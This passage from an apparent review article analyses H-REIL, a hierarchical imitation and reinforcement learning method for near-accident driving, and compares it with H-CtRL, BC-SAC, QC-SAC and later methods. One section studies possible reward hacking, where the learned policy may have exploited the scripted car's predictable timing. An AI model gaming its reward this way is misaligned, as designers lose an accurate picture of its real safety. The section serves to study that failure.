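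The comparison with IL has a different problem: H-REIL was trained in the simulator with a penalty for collisions, while IL was trained only on demonstrations. H-REIL's advantage could therefore come from its two separate modes, from the simulator training, or from both. A fairer comparison would be with an IL policy trained further on the same reward, with the same amount of simulator training, much like the combined policy that Lu and colleagues later trained at Waymo. Without that comparison, H-REIL's results support combining imitation and reinforcement learning, but not necessarily arranging them in a hierarchy.

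Repeating the experiments to fill these gaps would take some guesswork, because Cao and colleagues don't report the switching interval, the reward weights, or how many runs the high-level policy was trained on. *Stanford-ILIAD*, Code Maven's 2024 list of the lab's 52 public code repositories, includes CARLO but nothing named after H-REIL.

### One scripted car

The tests used the same kinds of situation as the training, with the same programmed ado car. Random starting positions prevent H-REIL from simply memorising a run, but the tests don't show how it would cope with a car that behaves differently. Cao and colleagues say the method extends easily to several other cars, but they didn't test this.

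H-REIL's developers acknowledge that they designed the scenarios by hand, and suggest generating them automatically. Automatic generation has since become an active area of research. *ScenePilot* (2026) describes a generator that searches for scenarios close to the limit of what is feasible. One experiment generated 100 unprotected left turns with CARLA's built-in autopilot driving, then replayed them with six other drivers, three of them trained by reinforcement learning. A test like this would suit H-REIL because the scenarios would come from outside its training.

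*CriticalScenes* (2026) constructs collision courses from ordinary driving recordings, along with examples of how to avoid the collisions. These examples could supply the demonstrations that ordinary logs lack. The paper also stresses the value of closed-loop testing, in which the car's actions affect what happens next. Many evaluations only compare a planned path with an expert's, which can miss errors that build up as the car keeps driving. H-REIL's tests were already closed-loop, so they still hold up in this respect.

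All the tests took place in simulation. On a real road, a detector may miss a car or mistake a shadow for one, and other drivers react to the autonomous car in ways that scripted cars do not. Delavari and colleagues still list the transfer from simulation to real driving among the field's open problems.

Cao and colleagues acknowledge the number of modes as the other limit. They mention encouraging preliminary experiments with more than two, but suggest that extra modes would be useful mainly for other robotic tasks. They consider them unnecessary for near-accident driving, because people in danger seldom care about finer points like comfort. Their own results give a reason to doubt this, since they note that even timid driving may not avoid a collision in the difficult version of Wrong Direction. A third mode that swerves out of the way of an oncoming car might help when slowing down isn't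 enough.

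## What does it show about safety?

In the abstract of the H-REIL paper, Cao and colleagues claim "higher efficiency and safety compared to other methods". But in their tests, H-REIL drove faster than its own timid mode and had a comparable collision rate. The safety claim therefore refers to a better balance of speed and collisions, and the results give no reason to prefer H-REIL to the timid mode if the only goal is to avoid a crash.

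### The price of a crash

Whether a balance between safety and speed is good depends on how much saved time would justify a crash. In an invented example, the timid car crashes in 4% of difficult runs and H-REIL in 6%, but H-REIL arrives five seconds sooner on average. Half of all runs are difficult, so over 100 runs H-REIL would crash one more time and save about eight minutes, which few people would accept on a real road.

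The reward weights set this trade-off during training. Cao and colleagues chose the weights to make switching worthwhile, so the balance H-REIL learned reflects their choice.

A heavier safety weight doesn't always make a car safer. Lee and Kong (2025), in *Learning-based Autonomous Oversteer Control and Collision Avoidance*, trained a simulated car to recover from a skid without hitting anything. When they raised the weight on avoiding obstacles from 0.8 to 1.2, the success rate fell from 81.8% to 65%. They suggest the car became too cautious to carry out the recovery. Collision rates are therefore better evidence of safety than the size of a penalty.

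### What did the car exploit?

In the figure for Wrong Direction, Cao and colleagues label the ego car's early slowing "reward hacking", which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. They don't explain in the caption or the text why the term applies, and slowing for an oncoming car seems sensible.

The ego car probably learned the ado car's scripted behavior. The ado car enters the lane and later leaves the road, so after enough training runs the high-level policy could learn that the lane will clear. The ego car then only has to slow down a little early on to arrive after the ado car has gone. This avoids the collision penalty but adds a short delay. A human driver facing an oncoming car can't count on it driving off the road.

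The path alone can't confirm that the policy relied on the ado car's usual timing, because a careful policy might slow down at the same point. Changing the script so that the ado car stayed in the lane two seconds longer would help to tell them apart, since a policy that relied on the timing would probably crash more often, while a careful one would keep slowing down. Cao and colleagues don't report such a test.

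If this explanation is right, the problem was that the ado car was too predictable. The reward was not at fault, because it penalises delay and collisions, and the ego car kept both low. The remedy would be to vary the ado car's behaviour rather than adjust the reward's weights. The figure comes from CARLO and the published collision rates come from CARLA, but the ado car follows a program in both, so some of H-REIL's success may come from learning to predict that program.

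### Safe controllers instead of copied drivers

A year after H-REIL, *A Safe Hierarchical Planning Framework for Complex Driving Scenarios* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2021) presented a similar hierarchical system called H-CtRL and cited H-REIL as earlier work. H-CtRL also uses reinforcement learning to choose which low-level controller drives the car, but its nine controllers are conventional ones that calculate a route and learn nothing from demonstrations.

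Leaving aside a term for the final position, each controller looks for the actions that minimise

Σₜ *L*(*oₜ*, *aₜ*), subject to *g*(*oₜ*, *aₜ*) < 0

Here *L* is a cost that rises as the car strays from its reference path and speed, and *g* expresses limits such as keeping clear of obstacles. The nine controllers have different target speeds, from 0 to 9 metres per second. The high-level policy picks one controller every second.

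Li and colleagues tested H-CtRL among cars replayed from recordings of a real intersection and a real roundabout. They ran each driver 100 times per location:

| Driver | Intersection: collisions | Intersection: finished in 50 s | Roundabout: collisions | Roundabout: finished in 50 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious controller (3 m/s) | 7% | 24% | 5% | 17% |
| Aggressive controller (9 m/s) | 59% | 9% | 47% | 22% |
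| Random switching | 36% | 17% | 32% | 28% |
| H-CtRL | 10% | 85% | 8% | 91% |

Collision rates of 10% and 8% contradict the abstract's claim that "safety is guaranteed" by the low-level controllers, in any ordinary sense of the phrase. The paper says that controllers with a high target speed can sacrifice safety to get past obstacles, and it lists controller failure among the reasons a run can end early. The theorem behind the controllers shows that the calculation converges to a plan better than similar plans, but it can't ensure that other cars will move as the plan assumes. Some of the replayed cars may have driven into the ego car because they can't react to it, but Li and colleagues don't break down the causes of the collisions.

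Like H-REIL's, H-CtRL's learned switch did far better than random switching and had slightly more collisions than the cautious controller, although a gap of three percentage points could be chance. The cautious controller's low collision rate is less impressive because it completed few trips, and a car can avoid most accidents at an intersection by never entering it. At the intersection, the cautious controller had 7 collisions and 24 completed trips, or 0.29 collisions per completed trip. H-CtRL had 10 collisions and 85 completed trips, or 0.12, so it was safer by this measure. Collisions per completed trip would be a useful figure for H-REIL too.

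### One policy instead of two modes

At Waymo, Lu and colleagues combined imitation and reinforcement learning without a hierarchy. Their method, BC-SAC, trains a single policy to maximise

E[ Σₜ γᵗ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*) ] + λ E[ log *π*(*a* | *s*) ]

The first term is the expected reward, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The second is higher when the policy gives a high probability to the actions that human drivers took, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the policy in common situations, but in rare ones there is little human driving to copy, so the policy learns mostly from the reward. It can therefore learn to brake harder than any demonstrator did, whereas H-REIL can only choose between the drivers it has copied.

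The reduction in failures of over 38% refers to the hardest 1% of test scenes. BC-SAC failed in 2.59% of these scenes, while the stronger of two imitation methods, which also practised in the simulator, failed in 4.21%. Across all scenes, BC-SAC failed slightly more often than that method (2.81% against 2.45%), though the difference may be due to chance. BC-SAC also covered only 88% of the human driver's distance, while the imitation method covered 97%. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without a major loss of safety.

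In 15 of the 40 BC-SAC failures examined, another car hit the ego car because the other car was replaying a recording and could not respond to what the ego car did. This happened in only 6 of the 40 failures examined for the imitation method. An unrealistic simulator can therefore make a policy look worse than it is, as well as better.

BC-SAC also depends on a human choice. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they set the balance between imitation and reward by rule of thumb.

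### Learning from flawed drivers

BC-SAC depends on demonstrators who mostly know what to do, and in some emergencies they may not. In Lee and Kong's skid test, a sudden sideways kick makes the car slide on a slippery road with obstacles ahead. They collected 21 minutes of demonstrations from a person using a racing wheel, who succeeded in only about 15% of 100 test runs. In 500 runs, pure imitation succeeded 0.4% of the time, pure reinforcement learning 19%, and BC-SAC 34.6%. Lee and Kong's method, QC-SAC, succeeded 81.8% of the time.

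The QC-SAC paper attributes BC-SAC's difficulty to a conflict between its reward and imitation terms. If a demonstrator steers the wrong way, the reward term makes that action less likely, while the imitation term makes it more likely. QC-SAC estimates the future reward of each demonstrated action and ignores actions with low estimates. It also adds its own successful runs to the demonstrations, so the examples improve during training.

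This is a harder problem than H-REIL's, and H-REIL's design would probably suit it badly, because switching between two drivers is unlikely to help if neither can control a skid. QC-SAC is not ready for the road either. Its success rate was still 78.2% when the simulation included a physical steering system, but fell to 37% when the road had 20% less grip than in training. Lee and Kong have not tested it in a real car.

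Zhangjie Cao, one of H-REIL's two first authors, later studied flawed demonstrations more generally in a doctoral thesis, *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations* (Cao, 2022). Cao distinguishes demonstrations that perform a task poorly, those that come from a different kind of robot but can be translated, and those that the learning robot can't reproduce at all. H-REIL's aggressive driver is an example of the first kind because it controls the same car but crashes too often.

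The thesis cites H-REIL among standard imitation methods that often assume optimal experts. Each H-REIL branch does copy its driver as though every action were right, and only the high-level policy allows for a driver being wrong in some situations. Still, the citation seems odd because the H-REIL paper says its experts need not be optimal for the true reward.

One of the thesis's methods had already appeared in a paper by Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Confidence-Aware Imitation Learning from Demonstrations with Varying Optimality*. It gives every recorded pair of a state and an action a weight, *w*(*s*, *a*), which reflects how much the learner should trust it. Training repeats three steps:

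1. The learner imitates the weighted data and infers a reward function that would explain the behaviour.
2. The method checks whether this reward function puts a few recorded runs in the correct order, from best to worst.
3. It adjusts the weights to reduce the ranking errors.

In the experiments, Cao used 200 recorded runs per task, and only 5% of them came with a ranking.

An aggressive driver might start quickly on an empty road but brake too late at a blind junction. Confidence-aware imitation could give the quick start a high weight and the late braking a low one. H-REIL's aggressive branch learns both, so H-REIL can avoid the late braking only by switching to the timid branch in time. H-REIL's advantage is that nobody has to judge individual runs and each driving style stays consistent. The confidence-aware method's tests used simulated robots and a real robot arm, so they don't show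 which approach would work better for near-accident driving.

### Where the combination stands now

Imitation followed by reinforcement learning is now a common way to train driving systems. The survey *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes imitation as the initial stage and reinforcement learning as one of several ways to refine the result. In these systems, refinement changes the imitated policy itself, whereas H-REIL keeps its imitated branches fixed and trains only the switch between them.

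Lian, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Fine-tuning is Not Enough* that refining an imitated policy can make it drift away from good behaviour, and that its starting point limits how good it can become. H-REIL's branches can't drift because they don't change, but this also limits their performance even more strictly. Lian and colleagues instead train imitation and reinforcement learning in parallel branches. They report better results than existing fine-tuning methods, including some corrections of poor human driving.

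*PerlAD* (2026) reduces the computation needed for the reinforcement learning stage by training in a simplified simulation built from recorded data, without generating camera images. On the Bench2Drive benchmark, its driving score was 10.29% higher than that of the previous reinforcement learning method for end-to-end driving. The evaluation also included dangerous situations with hidden road users, as in H-REIL's left turn behind a truck.

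Demonstrations can also guide a policy without limiting it. In *Bootstrapping Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Policies for Autonomous Driving*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2025) wrote simple rules for overtaking on a highway. The rules guide the learner early in training and supply extra examples, but the learner can then improve on them. H-REIL's hand-written drivers could have been used in a similar way.

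*DriveZero* (2026) largely reverses H-REIL's order. A teacher policy first learns by reinforcement learning alone, in traffic scenes built from real recordings. It has information that a camera would not provide, and it already drives better than the humans in those recordings. A camera-only policy can then learn from the teacher. This weakens H-REIL's case for imitating people at the lower level, at least when the aim is to drive well. Imitation is still clearly useful for reproducing a particular human style.

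### The AI safety grant

The H-REIL paper acknowledges a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from powerful technologies. The grant apparently went to Dorsa Sadigh, the paper's last author, though the grant number does not identify the recipient. Conn (2018), in *$2 Million Donated to Keep Artificial General Intelligence Beneficial and Robust*, lists ten grants, including $250,000 for Sadigh and none for the other H-REIL authors. The funding round concerned artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's.

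The connection to that subject is slight. The H-REIL paper makes no argument about advanced AI, and the Toyota Research Institute also helped fund the work. The grant's abstract, in the Future of Life Institute's *Safe Learning and Verification of Human-AI Systems* (2023), is closer to ordinary driving. It proposes learning people's differing preferences by asking them to compare options, and mentions how cautiously passengers might want a self-driving car to drive. Such comparisons could have provided a basis for H-REIL's reward weights, but Cao and colleagues set the weights themselves and asked people only to rate the finished driving.
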